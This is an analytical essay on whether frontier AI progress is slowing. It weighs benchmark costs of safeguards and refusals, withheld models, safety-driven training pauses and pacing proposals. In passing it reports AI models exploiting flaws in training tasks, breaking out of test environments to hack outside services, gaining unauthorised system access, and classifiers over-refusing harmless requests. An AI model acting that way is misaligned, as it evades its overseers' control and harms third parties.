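The definition works when safety training is a separate last step, but less well for a commercial model that learns programming and caution in the same months, because gains from the programming training can hide losses from the safety training. A fairer comparison would use a model that had the same training without the safety part. Anthropic makes something close to this, a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Running the standard benchmarks on it and on the finished model would directly estimate how much safety training lowers scores.

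### How evaluators count refusals

If a filter or refusal affects a share *f* of the tasks, the score falls by

$$f\,(s-s')$$

where *s* is the success rate the model would have had on those tasks and *s′* is the rate it gets credit for. When an evaluator counts refusals as failures, *s′* is zero.

This became a practical problem with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. When its classifiers flag a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in under 5% of sessions and that the classifiers sometimes flagged harmless requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's coding tool showed the switch to Opus only in a separate log, while the API that most evaluators used returned a refusal. Those evaluators had to choose between retrying the request on Opus and marking it as failed.

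When Fable refused a task, Artificial Analysis let Opus answer instead. This happened on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. Suppose Fable would have solved 60% of those tasks and Opus solves 45%. The fallback would then lower Fable's overall score by 1.2 points, while counting every refusal as a failure would lower it by 4.8, so two careful evaluators could publish noticeably different scores for the same model.

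Users cannot always tell when a safeguard has weakened a model's answers. According to jc-aiwiki, a website that summarises Fable 5's documentation, one safeguard weakened the model's answers to requests about developing frontier language models without notifying the user. It affected an estimated 0.03% of traffic. An evaluator testing Fable 5 on AI research could have mistaken these answers for the model's best work. Anthropic soon revised its account of the safeguard. Two days after release, the changelog in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 referred to an "initial version".

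Filters can also use extra computing power, which doesn't affect benchmark scores unless the benchmark measures it. In January 2025, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported that one set of classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points but added 24% to the computation needed to run the model.

### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic sells the same model under two names, Fable and Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the only difference is Mythos's more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. The gap between their benchmark scores should therefore show how much Fable's extra safeguards lower its score. The comparison can't detect any skill the model lost in training, because both versions would lack it.

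The newest pair is the least useful for this purpose. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the two share an underlying model, but the launch results described in Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) include no test with scores for both. Fable has the coding scores, and Mythos has the leading cybersecurity and protein-design scores. Fable still led in coding with its safeguards in place. It scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a code change is good enough to accept into a real project, against 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

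Earlier versions allow a direct comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models gives results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 long technical tasks, for both the 5 and 5.1 pairs. The other figures below come from jc-aiwiki's summary of the June documentation. To convert each gap into time, the last column uses log odds and assumes a benchmark slope of 0.2 and frontier progress of 14 ECI points a year. (Scores on the OTIS Mock AIME imply a slope of about 0.22.)

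| Version and test | Fable | Mythos | Gap in points | Months of frontier progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, SWE-bench Pro | 80% | 80.3% | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 5, SWE-bench Verified | 95% | 95.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.3% | 88% | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| 5, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 42% | 45% | 3 | 0.5 |
| 5.1, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 55.8% | 60.9% | 5.1 | 0.9 |

The two SWE-bench gaps are too small to mean much. The Decoder even gives 80.3% as Fable's own score on SWE-bench Pro.

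The pace of progress on Terminal-Bench itself is consistent with the table for the 5.1 pair. Mythos's score rose from 45% to 60.9% in the 84 days between the two releases. At that rate, the gap between Fable and Mythos equals 27 days of progress, although this check relies on one developer's progress on one test.

In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) calls the 5.1-point gap real because each model's score has a standard error of about two points. The evidence is weaker than that suggests, because the standard error of the difference between two such scores is larger, between 2.3 and 2.8 points. Based on the scores alone, the loss could be anywhere from roughly nothing to two months. But Anthropic can see which tasks its safeguards interrupted, and in a footnote paddo quotes, the company attributes the gap to "earlier, less precise" safeguards. The current ones may therefore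 lower scores less.

None of the 66 tasks is supposed to be about hacking. paddo infers that the cybersecurity classifier was reacting to things like low-level code for graphics chips, and the loss does look like a side effect. On tests of actual hacking, the loss is deliberate. VibeCodeHQ reproduces Anthropic's results on four of these tests, where Mythos 5 scored between 24% and 88.4% and Fable 5 scored zero every time. Zero has no finite log odds, so these losses can't be converted into months.

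On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the apparent loss depends heavily on how evaluators score refusals. Digital Applied (2026) reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a refusal and passed to Opus 4.8 partway through. The overall gap was only 3.7 points, so Opus must have completed most of those attempts successfully. If the evaluators had counted them all as failures, Fable would have scored around 70%, assuming they were about as hard as the rest. The apparent loss would then have been five months instead of just over one.

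Anthropic did use the harsher rule on two other tests. According to paddo, Fable 5.1 got zero whenever the safeguards intervened on OSWorld, which tests computer use, or on AutomationBench. Anthropic's summary table gives a single score for Fable and Mythos on each test, so it doesn't show how much the safeguards lowered Fable's scores.

By the same conversion, Huang's 15-point losses equal about 2.7 months if accuracy fell from 50% to 35%, or 3.3 months if it fell from 80% to 65%. These figures are only a guide to scale, because nobody has shown that a frontier model loses that much accuracy.

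Public scores for Fable include the effect of its safeguards when evaluators leave them on. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the model 65 points with the default fallback on. A graph of the frontier based on such scores slightly understates what the underlying model can do.

### Constant and growing losses

Suppose the frontier would rise by *g* points a year without safety measures, and that those measures cost *L* points at time *t*. The measured frontier is

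$$M(t)=C_0+g\,t-L(t)$$

and its slope is $g-L'(t)$, where $L'(t)$ is how fast the loss is growing. A constant loss doesn't affect the slope. In this invented example, *g* is 14 and the loss starts at one point:

| Year | No safety measures | Constant loss | Loss growing by 2 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 149 | 149 |
| 1 | 164 | 163 | 161 |
| 2 | 178 | 177 | 173 |
| 3 | 192 | 191 | 185 |

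If safety training lowers scores by a constant amount, the frontier reaches every level 26 days late but still gains 14 points a year. Capability is lower than it would otherwise have been, but progress is no slower. If the loss grows, the frontier gains only 12 points a year and falls further behind over time.

If a developer added a safeguard for the first time and it lowered scores by one point, the record benchmark score would stay flat for up to 26 days, since a record can't fall, and then rise at its earlier rate. Someone looking only at those weeks could mistake the pause for the start of a slowdown.

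Safety measures would halve the current pace of progress only if the loss they cause grew by seven ECI points a year. After one year, a model that would otherwise have scored 50% on a test with a slope of 0.2 would score about 20%. The Fable and Mythos results show no loss close to that size.

Their gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0 widened from 3 points in June to 5.1 in September, but the change is smaller than its standard error of more than three points. The gap could move in either direction. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, and if each stronger model needs a wider margin, the loss will grow. But Anthropic also made the classifiers more accurate, and paddo reports that, by the company's own count, the cybersecurity safeguards now wrongly block 60% fewer requests. Two releases are too few to show which effect is larger.

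## Have safety delays and withheld models slowed progress?

Safety concerns can also lead a developer to delay training, which leaves it with a weaker model than it would otherwise have had. If the developer instead delays a release, or restricts a finished model to selected customers, it can still use the model in its own research. But most outsiders can't test the model, so public graphs usually leave it out.

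Release delays and restrictions keep the public frontier behind the internal frontier, which is the best model any developer has. A constant delay, like a constant loss from safety training, lowers the public trend line without changing its slope. If the delay grew by a month every year, the public slope would fall from 14 ECI points a year to 12.8, even though developers were improving their models as fast as before.

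### GPT-4 and the call for a six-month pause

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The company said it spent six of those months making the model safer and better aligned. Some of that work was ordinary post-training that also made GPT-4 more useful, so safety alone probably caused a shorter delay.

The wait moved GPT-4's point on the graph up to seven months to the right and made the flat stretch after it look shorter. If OpenAI had released an equally good model in August 2022, and Claude 3 Opus had still come out in February 2024, the record would have stood for about 18 months instead of 50 weeks.

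Eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Signatories included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading developer announced it would comply. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time, but he also criticised the letter. In May, Google said it was training Gemini.

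An industry-wide pause would have produced a flat year much like the one after GPT-4, so the graph alone can't rule out a pause. But the developers' own statements make it very unlikely that the letter caused the flat year.

### How far ahead was Claude Mythos Preview?

The best-documented withheld model is Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, its staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour alignment review. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available, mainly because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic gave a small group of partners access for defensive work. Its safety policy did not require this restriction.

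Epoch AI lists no score for Mythos Preview, but a rough estimate is possible. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic used its own version of the ECI to compare both models with the trend of its earlier ones. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line and Opus 4.7 was 1.0 above it, which puts Mythos Preview about 4.5 points ahead of Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 scored 155.9 on the public index. If a point means about the same on both scales, Mythos Preview would have scored about 160.4. (Anthropic warns that the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, though its models have gained about 14 points a year on each.)

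| From | Public record | Estimated lead of Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 156.2 | 4.2 points |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.6 | 1.9 points |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | none (1.3 behind) |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | none (2.1 behind) |

On this estimate, Mythos Preview was stronger than any public model for 58 days, the last 16 of them after Anthropic had announced it. If it was one and a half points better than estimated, the gap lasted 105 days, until Anthropic released Fable 5. The lead in the first row is probably too large, because the version in use that February was an early one. OpenAI presumably also had GPT-5.5 Pro for some time before releasing it, so the true gap between public and internal models could have been wider at any of these dates.

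Anthropic's withholding of Mythos Preview barely affected the public trend. On 7 April the public record was about one point below Epoch AI's trend line. If Anthropic had released the model that day, the record would have been about one point above the line. Both values are well inside the prediction interval.

The gap was much larger in cybersecurity, the area that had worried Anthropic. Epoch AI analyzed about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. Publicly available models were therefore a poor guide to the hacking ability that existed that spring.

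### The jump on Anthropic's own index

Anthropic also tested whether the pace of progress changed with Mythos Preview. Its version of the ECI draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic fitted a line with one bend to its record-setting models, placing the bend at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn. The slope after the bend was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the slope before it.

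The range is wide because the later segments contain few models. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only two months before the Mythos announcement, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes its score uncertain. Anthropic concluded that its progress had sped up leading up to Mythos Preview, but said it didn't know whether the faster pace would last.

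Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled its pace of progress:

- Staff attributed the advances they could identify to human research, done without much help from AI. Anthropic kept the details secret.
- The jump reflects how the company built Mythos Preview, so it can't show what Mythos Preview itself would contribute to later models.
- Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power. Anthropic estimated that the overall speed-up was less than twofold.
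- Several early reports that the model had made major research contributions turned out to be exaggerated.

The staff's rough estimate suggests that a model withheld from the public can still speed up its developer's research.

Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that Naam came to a less dramatic conclusion after comparing the model with those of other developers. Naam thought Claude had gone from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead, without any overall acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether that analysis was meaningful. The estimate of 160.4 is consistent with Naam's view, since it puts Mythos Preview about two points above OpenAI's best public model at the time. Neither side's reading suggests a slowdown, and METR's later assessment, which drew on internal models, found that Anthropic had sped up.

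### Confirmed pauses in training

Only delays to training directly hold back the internal frontier. Anthropic and OpenAI both confirmed such delays in 2026, and most were short.

In February, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning (RL) on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to exploit flaws in its training tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a freeze in April, lasting about a month, on changes to the company's RL environments, the tasks and software in which models practise. Training continued during the freeze, but around the same time Anthropic moved some pretraining and RL researchers and roughly 150 product engineers to security work.

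The longer pauses followed security incidents that summer. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, as Forlini (2026) describes in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI then stopped RL on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer, restarting it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Forlini reports that OpenAI had never paused development over safety before.

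Anthropic at first said its guardrails made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused training in its riskier RL environments for several weeks, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Most of that training had resumed by then.

If a developer that would otherwise gain 14 ECI points a year made no progress during a pause, it would lose 0.1 points in three days, 0.5 in two weeks and 1.3 in five weeks. The real losses were probably smaller, because both companies continued other research. Even the largest estimate is close to the one-point shift that can occur when Epoch AI re-estimates its index. Still, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges "great cost and delays to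 frontier research", which is good evidence that research moved more slowly than it otherwise would have.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which adds about 20% to the computation needed for the work it covers. If a developer's computing power tripled every year and its progress depended on nothing else, needing 20% more computation for the same training would put it two months behind. That delay wouldn't grow as long as the overhead stayed at 20%, so this wouldn't slow the rate of progress either. The actual delay should be smaller, since progress also comes from better methods and the monitoring doesn't cover all computation.

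### Did safety delays cause the summer lull?

Claude Fable 5 held the ECI record for 86 days, from 9 June 2026 until GPT-6 Astra appeared on 3 September. Safety work explains part of this gap. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the most dangerous level in its safety framework. OpenAI later confirmed this and said that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks. If Astra had appeared four weeks earlier with the same score, the record would have stood for 58 days.

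Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI also limited Astra to businesses at first, giving them access on 3 September so that they could fix security flaws. OpenAI promised wider access within days.

Astra scored 169, almost four points above the trend line for its release date, and the records set in November were higher still. The safety delays therefore probably lengthened a flat stretch in the scores without lowering the trend. Astra might also have scored lower if OpenAI had released it four weeks earlier, before its training was finished.

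### Which policies had taken effect by December?

Anthropic had promised to stop training stronger models if its safety measures were not adequate for them. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains two of the company's arguments. The first is that less responsible developers could take the lead if Anthropic slowed down alone. The second is that the old policy discouraged the company from declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level, because that would trigger costly precautions or a pause.

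Anthropic paused some training that summer even though it had dropped its commitment to pause. OpenAI still had a similar commitment. Its framework required it to pause development if a model reached the Critical level, according to Forlini.

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. SmarterX later counted more than 1,300 signatures. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the call.

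In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Amodei proposed laws that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

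| Measure | Date in 2026 | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic ends its commitment to pause alone | February | In effect |
| US order restricting access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June | Took effect at once |
| Employees' letter on pacing | July | A request, with no legal force |
| White House accord with AI companies | September | In effect, but voluntary |
| Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days | November | Proposal |
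| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills in Congress | By December | None is law |

All three bills would let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Transformer describes only the SAFE AI Act as letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow, and most of that bill's provisions wouldn't take effect for 18 months. Six companies agreed under the White House accord to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in December. The accord doesn't require them to wait before training or releasing a model.

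The June order is the clearest case of a government restricting a finished frontier model. It required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, and Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to ensure compliance, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports. General access to Fable 5 returned within about a month. Fable 5 had already set the public record three days before the order, so the shutdown does not show up on the frontier graph, but users temporarily lost access to the best model.

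### The cost of a compulsory wait

At the current pace of 14 ECI points a year, stopping progress completely for 60 days would leave the frontier 2.3 points lower than it would otherwise be, and a 90-day stop would leave it 3.5 points lower. The bottom of Epoch AI's prediction interval in early December is 3.6 points below the trend line, so a single delay of either length could easily be mistaken for normal variation.

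Repeated waits are different. If each generation of models takes time *T* to build and a wait of length *w* follows it, the frontier's slope falls from *g* points a year to

$$g\,\frac{T}{T+w}$$

The effect depends greatly on how often developers would have to wait.

| Time to build each generation | No wait | 60 days each time | 90 days each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 14 points a year | 12.0 | 11.2 |
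| 6 months | 14 | 10.5 | 9.4 |
| 3 months | 14 | 8.4 | 7.0 |

These figures are too high for Amodei's proposal, which would delay only the use of a much stronger model to build its successor. Researchers could keep using the older model in the meantime. If the new model made research 1.5 times as fast, waiting 60 to 90 days to use it would put a developer only 20 to 30 days behind, a loss of about 0.8 to 1.2 points per wait. The setback would grow if models became more useful for research, reaching 40 to 60 days for a model that tripled the speed of research.

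The 60-day wait would also slow progress far less if it applied only to large jumps in capability, say once a year, than if it applied to every release. Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, for example, came out six weeks apart and differed by less than two ECI points.

### Does competition cancel one developer's delay?

When one developer delays a model, the next-best model holds the record. If Anthropic had withheld Fable 5 in June, GPT-5.5 Pro would have kept the record with a score less than a point lower, and the public frontier would have been about three weeks behind its actual level.

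Competition sometimes offsets only part of a delay. Without OpenAI's models, the record score among public models at the start of May 2026 would have been 155.9 instead of 161.7, a difference of about five months of progress. Anthropic had a stronger model but had also withheld it for safety reasons.

The effect of a delay is also harder to offset when rivals slow down at the same time. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after similar incidents. A legal requirement would deliberately slow every developer it covered at once, which is why supporters of pacing want coordination between companies and countries.

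Developers outside the United States could still catch up. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was the best Chinese model in Epoch AI's September data, with a score of 157.3, about five points below the record. If American developers slowed to 10.5 points a year and Chinese developers continued at 14, the gap would close in about a year and a half. A single 60- or 90-day wait would not close it. Chinese progress might also slow. The Next Web reported in September that US security agencies accuse six Chinese companies of training on the outputs of American models on an "industrial scale". If the accusation is true, weaker American models would give those companies less to learn from.

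### Can safety work speed progress up?

Some safety work also makes models more useful. InstructGPT's training lowered some benchmark scores, but people preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

In a more recent example, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its training mix during its April 2026 freeze, for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Repairing them should help capability as well as safety, because a model that learns to cheat on a programming task learns less about programming. However, Anthropic measured only the effect on behaviour. A model it deliberately trained on 80 flawed environments became willing to break out of simulated test environments and attack other systems.

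Safeguards can also let a company sell a model it would otherwise withhold. Anthropic released Fable 5, with stronger protections, nine weeks after announcing that Mythos Preview would not be generally available. Earlier safety work can prevent pauses too. OpenAI might not have needed to stop training to repair its test environments if they had been secure in July. Altman expects "confidence in safety to increasingly set the pace of AI progress", according to a post about the pause quoted by SmarterX.

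Not all safety work has such benefits. Filters that block hacking requests don't make a model better at anything else, and monitoring uses computing power that could have gone to research. Nobody has published an estimate of the net effect, and the documented delays can't establish whether safety work as a whole has slowed progress. Specific precautions caused delays of days or weeks, in a year when the best publicly available models improved faster than in 2025.

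## What graphs would be evidence for or against a slowdown?

A graph is evidence of a slowdown if it is more likely to appear when progress has slowed than when it has not. The likelihood ratio expresses how much more likely:

$$\text{LR}=\frac{P(\text{graph}\mid\text{progress has slowed})}{P(\text{graph}\mid\text{progress has not slowed})}$$

Multiplying the earlier odds of a slowdown by this ratio gives the new odds. If someone put the chance of a slowdown at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, a graph with a ratio of 8 should raise their odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. A graph with a ratio of 1 isn't evidence either way, however dramatic it looks, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against a slowdown.

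### How much one score can show

Suppose the ECI frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and the question is whether the pace has since halved to 7. Suppose also that record scores scatter around the trend line in a bell curve with a standard deviation σ of 2.5 points. If the two possible lines are *d* points apart and *m* is halfway between them, a score of *x* has a likelihood ratio of

$$\text{LR}=\exp\!\left(\frac{d\,(m-x)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

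A score exactly on the slower line is *d*/2 below the midpoint, so its ratio is $\exp(d^2/2\sigma^2)$.

| Months since the possible change | Gap between the lines | Ratio for a score on the slower line | Chance of a slowdown, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.75 points | 1.3 to 1 | 24% |
| 6 | 3.5 points | 2.7 to 1 | 40% |
| 9 | 5.25 points | 9 to 1 | 69% |
| 12 | 7 points | 50 to 1 | 93% |

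A score on the faster line is equally strong evidence against a slowdown, and a score halfway between the two lines isn't evidence either way. After only three months, even a score exactly on the slower line is very weak evidence of a slowdown, but people tend to argue about slowdowns within days of a disappointing release.

The figures depend heavily on the scatter. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for mid-November 2026 is 9.6 points wide, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. At that value, the ratio after twelve months is 18 to 1 instead of 50 to 1.

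The same formula gives the time needed to detect slowdowns of different sizes, again assuming scores that fall exactly on the slower line and a scatter of 2.5 points.

| New pace, down from 14 points a year | Months to reach 10 to 1 | Months to reach 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a complete stop) | 5 | 7 |
| 7 | 9 | 13 |
| 10.5 | 18 | 26 |
| 12 | 32 | 46 |

The last two rows match earlier examples. A compulsory 60-day wait after every six-month generation of models would cut the pace to 10.5 points a year, and a safety loss that grew by two points a year would cut it to 12. Observers judging by one score at a time would need a year and a half to find good evidence of the first slowdown and more than two and a half years for the second. Several independent record scores would shorten these times, but uncertainty about the trend's starting level would lengthen them.

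### What the prediction interval allows

Epoch AI fitted its trend line to data from 1 September 2026, and the last model in the fit was Claude Fable 5, from June. The November records were not in that data, so they were a fair test of the line. The interval for 12 November ran from 164.5 to 174.1, and the records, at about 174, were close to the upper limit. A new record below 164.5 would have been a warning of a slowdown.

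If the pace of progress had halved in June, the expected score on 9 November would have been about 165. The score of 174 favours an unchanged pace over a halved one by nearly 40 to 1. If a later refit lowered the score to 173, the ratio would still be more than 20 to 1. However, 174 is also well above the score expected at an unchanged pace. A likelihood ratio compares only two explanations, and when neither fits the result well, a third may be better, the obvious candidate here being that progress sped up.

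The November records will also make a slowdown harder to see for a while. Epoch AI publishes the interval up to 1 January 2027, when the lower limit is 166.2. The limit rises by about a quarter of a point a week, and at that rate it will reach 174 in August 2027. If frontier models had stopped improving altogether on 9 November 2026, the record would fall below the central line in April 2027 but stay inside the interval for nine months.

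A record that stayed flat until August would still be hard to interpret, because the strength of the evidence would depend on how much luck raised the November scores. If they were raised by luck and the true level was still on the September line, the flat record would favour a halved pace over an unchanged one by only about 5 to 1. If the true level was 174, the ratio would be in the hundreds. The August date would also change if the line were refitted with newer models. Adding GPT-6 Astra's 169 and Fable 5.2's 174 to the 13 models raises the slope from 14 points a year to about 16. With an interval of similar width, the lower limit would then reach 174 in May or June.

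Epoch AI designed the interval for new record-setting models, and using it to judge a record that is merely getting old produces false alarms. The record has dropped below the lower limit twice since reasoning models appeared:

- *Late November to 17 December 2024.* o1-mini's score of 136.6 was below the limit for about three weeks, soon after the reports of a scaling wall. OpenAI's o1 then raised the record by six points.
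- *Late October to 18 November 2025.* GPT-5 Pro's score of 150.3 was below it for about four weeks, just before a period of unusually fast progress.

It nearly happened again in summer 2026. The lower limit would have passed Fable 5's score on 17 September, but GPT-6 Astra set a new record two weeks earlier.

### How dated forecasts turned out

A dated forecast is a useful test because nobody can adjust it to fit the result, but progress can fall short of a forecast without slowing down. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt describes having seen a reasonable case for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Yet by Greenblatt's figures, the time horizon's doubling time had shortened from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 in 2025.

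Greenblatt lowered the chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. This changed the odds from 1:3 to about 1:5.7, so Greenblatt in effect treated the year's evidence as counting against very fast progress by 1.9 to 1. Later progress did not support this modest update. Greenblatt expected the time horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years, which, starting from GPT-5's horizon, would give 15 to 16 hours by 20 November 2026. On that day, Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of up to 27 hours.

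The new tasks differ from the old ones, so the comparison is rough. But METR's doubling time estimate of 3.6 months is also much shorter than 170 days. Greenblatt had considered a more pessimistic reading, in which o3 brought a one-off jump and growth then returned to its historical rate. Doubling every 210 days from o3's 94 minutes gives less than 11 hours.

Cotra, by contrast, raised a forecast. In March 2026, after METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra changed January's guess for the year-end time horizon from 24 hours to more than 100. The November figure is 1.9 doublings short of 100 hours, or nearly seven months of progress at the current pace, so the January forecast looks better than the March one. The comparison is imperfect because Cotra was forecasting for tasks like those in the old set and doubted that METR could make enough long tasks to measure a horizon of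 more than 100 hours.

The measurement of Opus 4.6 alone could not justify such a large revision. Its wide 95% interval implies a standard error of about 0.9 doublings. Given Claude Opus 4.5's horizon ten weeks earlier, a result of 12 hours is only about 1.5 times as likely under a three-month doubling time as under a seven-month one. Cotra also had other evidence, including AI agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months.

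Other forecasters expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027 as spending on reinforcement learning (RL) matured. While RL uses only a small share of a developer's computing budget, the developer can increase it much faster than the total budget. For example, if RL starts at 5% of the budget and grows tenfold a year while the budget grows fourfold, its share reaches 78% after three years. After that, RL can grow hardly any faster than the budget. By November 2026, neither the ECI graph nor METR's showed this slowdown. The forecasts that allowed until 2027 could still prove right. The argument behind them is sound, but predicting when the slowdown will happen requires knowing how much developers spend on RL.

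The time-horizon graph may be slow to reveal a slowdown. Suppose the doubling time went from 3.6 months back to seven, which roughly halves the growth rate. Starting from 27 hours, the time horizon would reach 49 hours after six months and 89 after twelve, instead of 86 and 272. If each measurement were as uncertain as the one for Opus 4.6, a result on the slower path would favor a slowdown by a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 to 1 after six months and 4.6 to 1 after twelve. A better set of long tasks that halved the measurement error would raise the twelve-month ratio to more than 400 to 1.

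Acceleration has also surprised forecasters. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November below 4%. If a rival model had put the chance at 40%, this result would raise its odds relative to theirs by a factor of at least 10. But the 1.7 figure is an estimate. The low end of METR's range for Anthropic's pace is 1.3 times the earlier rate, which would imply an AI speed-up of only about 1.2 and would be consistent with the forecast.

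### A jump or a new slope?

An unusually strong model can look like the start of a faster trend, and the return to normal can then look like a slowdown. Todd considered this problem in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model might have been a fluke, or a sign that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals. Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of computing power, bringing later gains forward at a rate it couldn't sustain. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model. AI might also have learnt general skills for long tasks, or might already have been making researchers much faster.

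Later scores should drift back towards the old line if the cause was one oversized training run, and pull further away from it if the acceleration is lasting. Todd named several indicators in advance, including whether the next one or two big releases would also be above the ECI trend. Claude Fable 5 was half a point above the September line, GPT-6 Astra was 3.7 points above it, and Fable 5.2 was about 6 points above it. These results favour an acceleration, although Fable 5's half point would not have been evidence of one on its own.

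Another of Todd's indicators was Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon, which Todd expected to be around six hours. This was a sensible choice because the test could still register changes at that length. Todd's estimate for the 50% horizon was 40 hours, longer than the longest task in the set, which took 30 hours.

A jump and a steeper slope can be hard to tell apart for a long time. In an invented example, one trend jumps by five points and then rises by 14 a year, while another rises by 22 a year without a jump. The lines cross after seven and a half months and are only three points apart after a year, when the data would favor one over the other by about 2 to 1 at best. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's index scores to check for a jump. A jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted the data quite well, whereas METR's single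 bend gave a slope 1.9 times as steep. Neither version shows a slowdown, but they lead to different forecasts.

### What each cause should leave behind

Finding a slowdown wouldn't show what caused it. Each proposed cause should affect some measurements and leave others on trend, and the ones it should leave on trend are often more informative.

| Cause | What should get worse | What should stay on trend |
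|---|---|---|
| Data shortage | Pretraining loss falls by less than expected for the computing power used, and progress slows most where examples are scarce | Tasks with plenty of examples or good automatic checks |
| Forgetting | The unrecovered loss on older tasks grows from version to version | Gains on the skills developers are training |
| Unreliability | The 80% time horizon grows more slowly than the 50% horizon, and fewer new successes are repeatable | The share of tasks a model passes at least once |
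| Safety training | The gap between a finished model and its "helpful-only" version widens | The scores of the helpful-only versions |
| Release delay | Public models fall further behind internal ones | The slope of the internal frontier |
| Slower growth in computing power | Most skills improve more slowly at about the same time | The gain from each tenfold increase in computing power |

Because a constant loss doesn't change the slope, the comparisons for the first five causes need at least two dates.

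Two causes can also produce the same pattern. A shortage of expert examples and a lack of automatic feedback both predict the weak judgement that Newsroom America reported, so that result is about equally likely under either cause. To tell the causes apart, a developer could train otherwise identical models, giving one many more expert examples and another much better feedback, and compare their progress.

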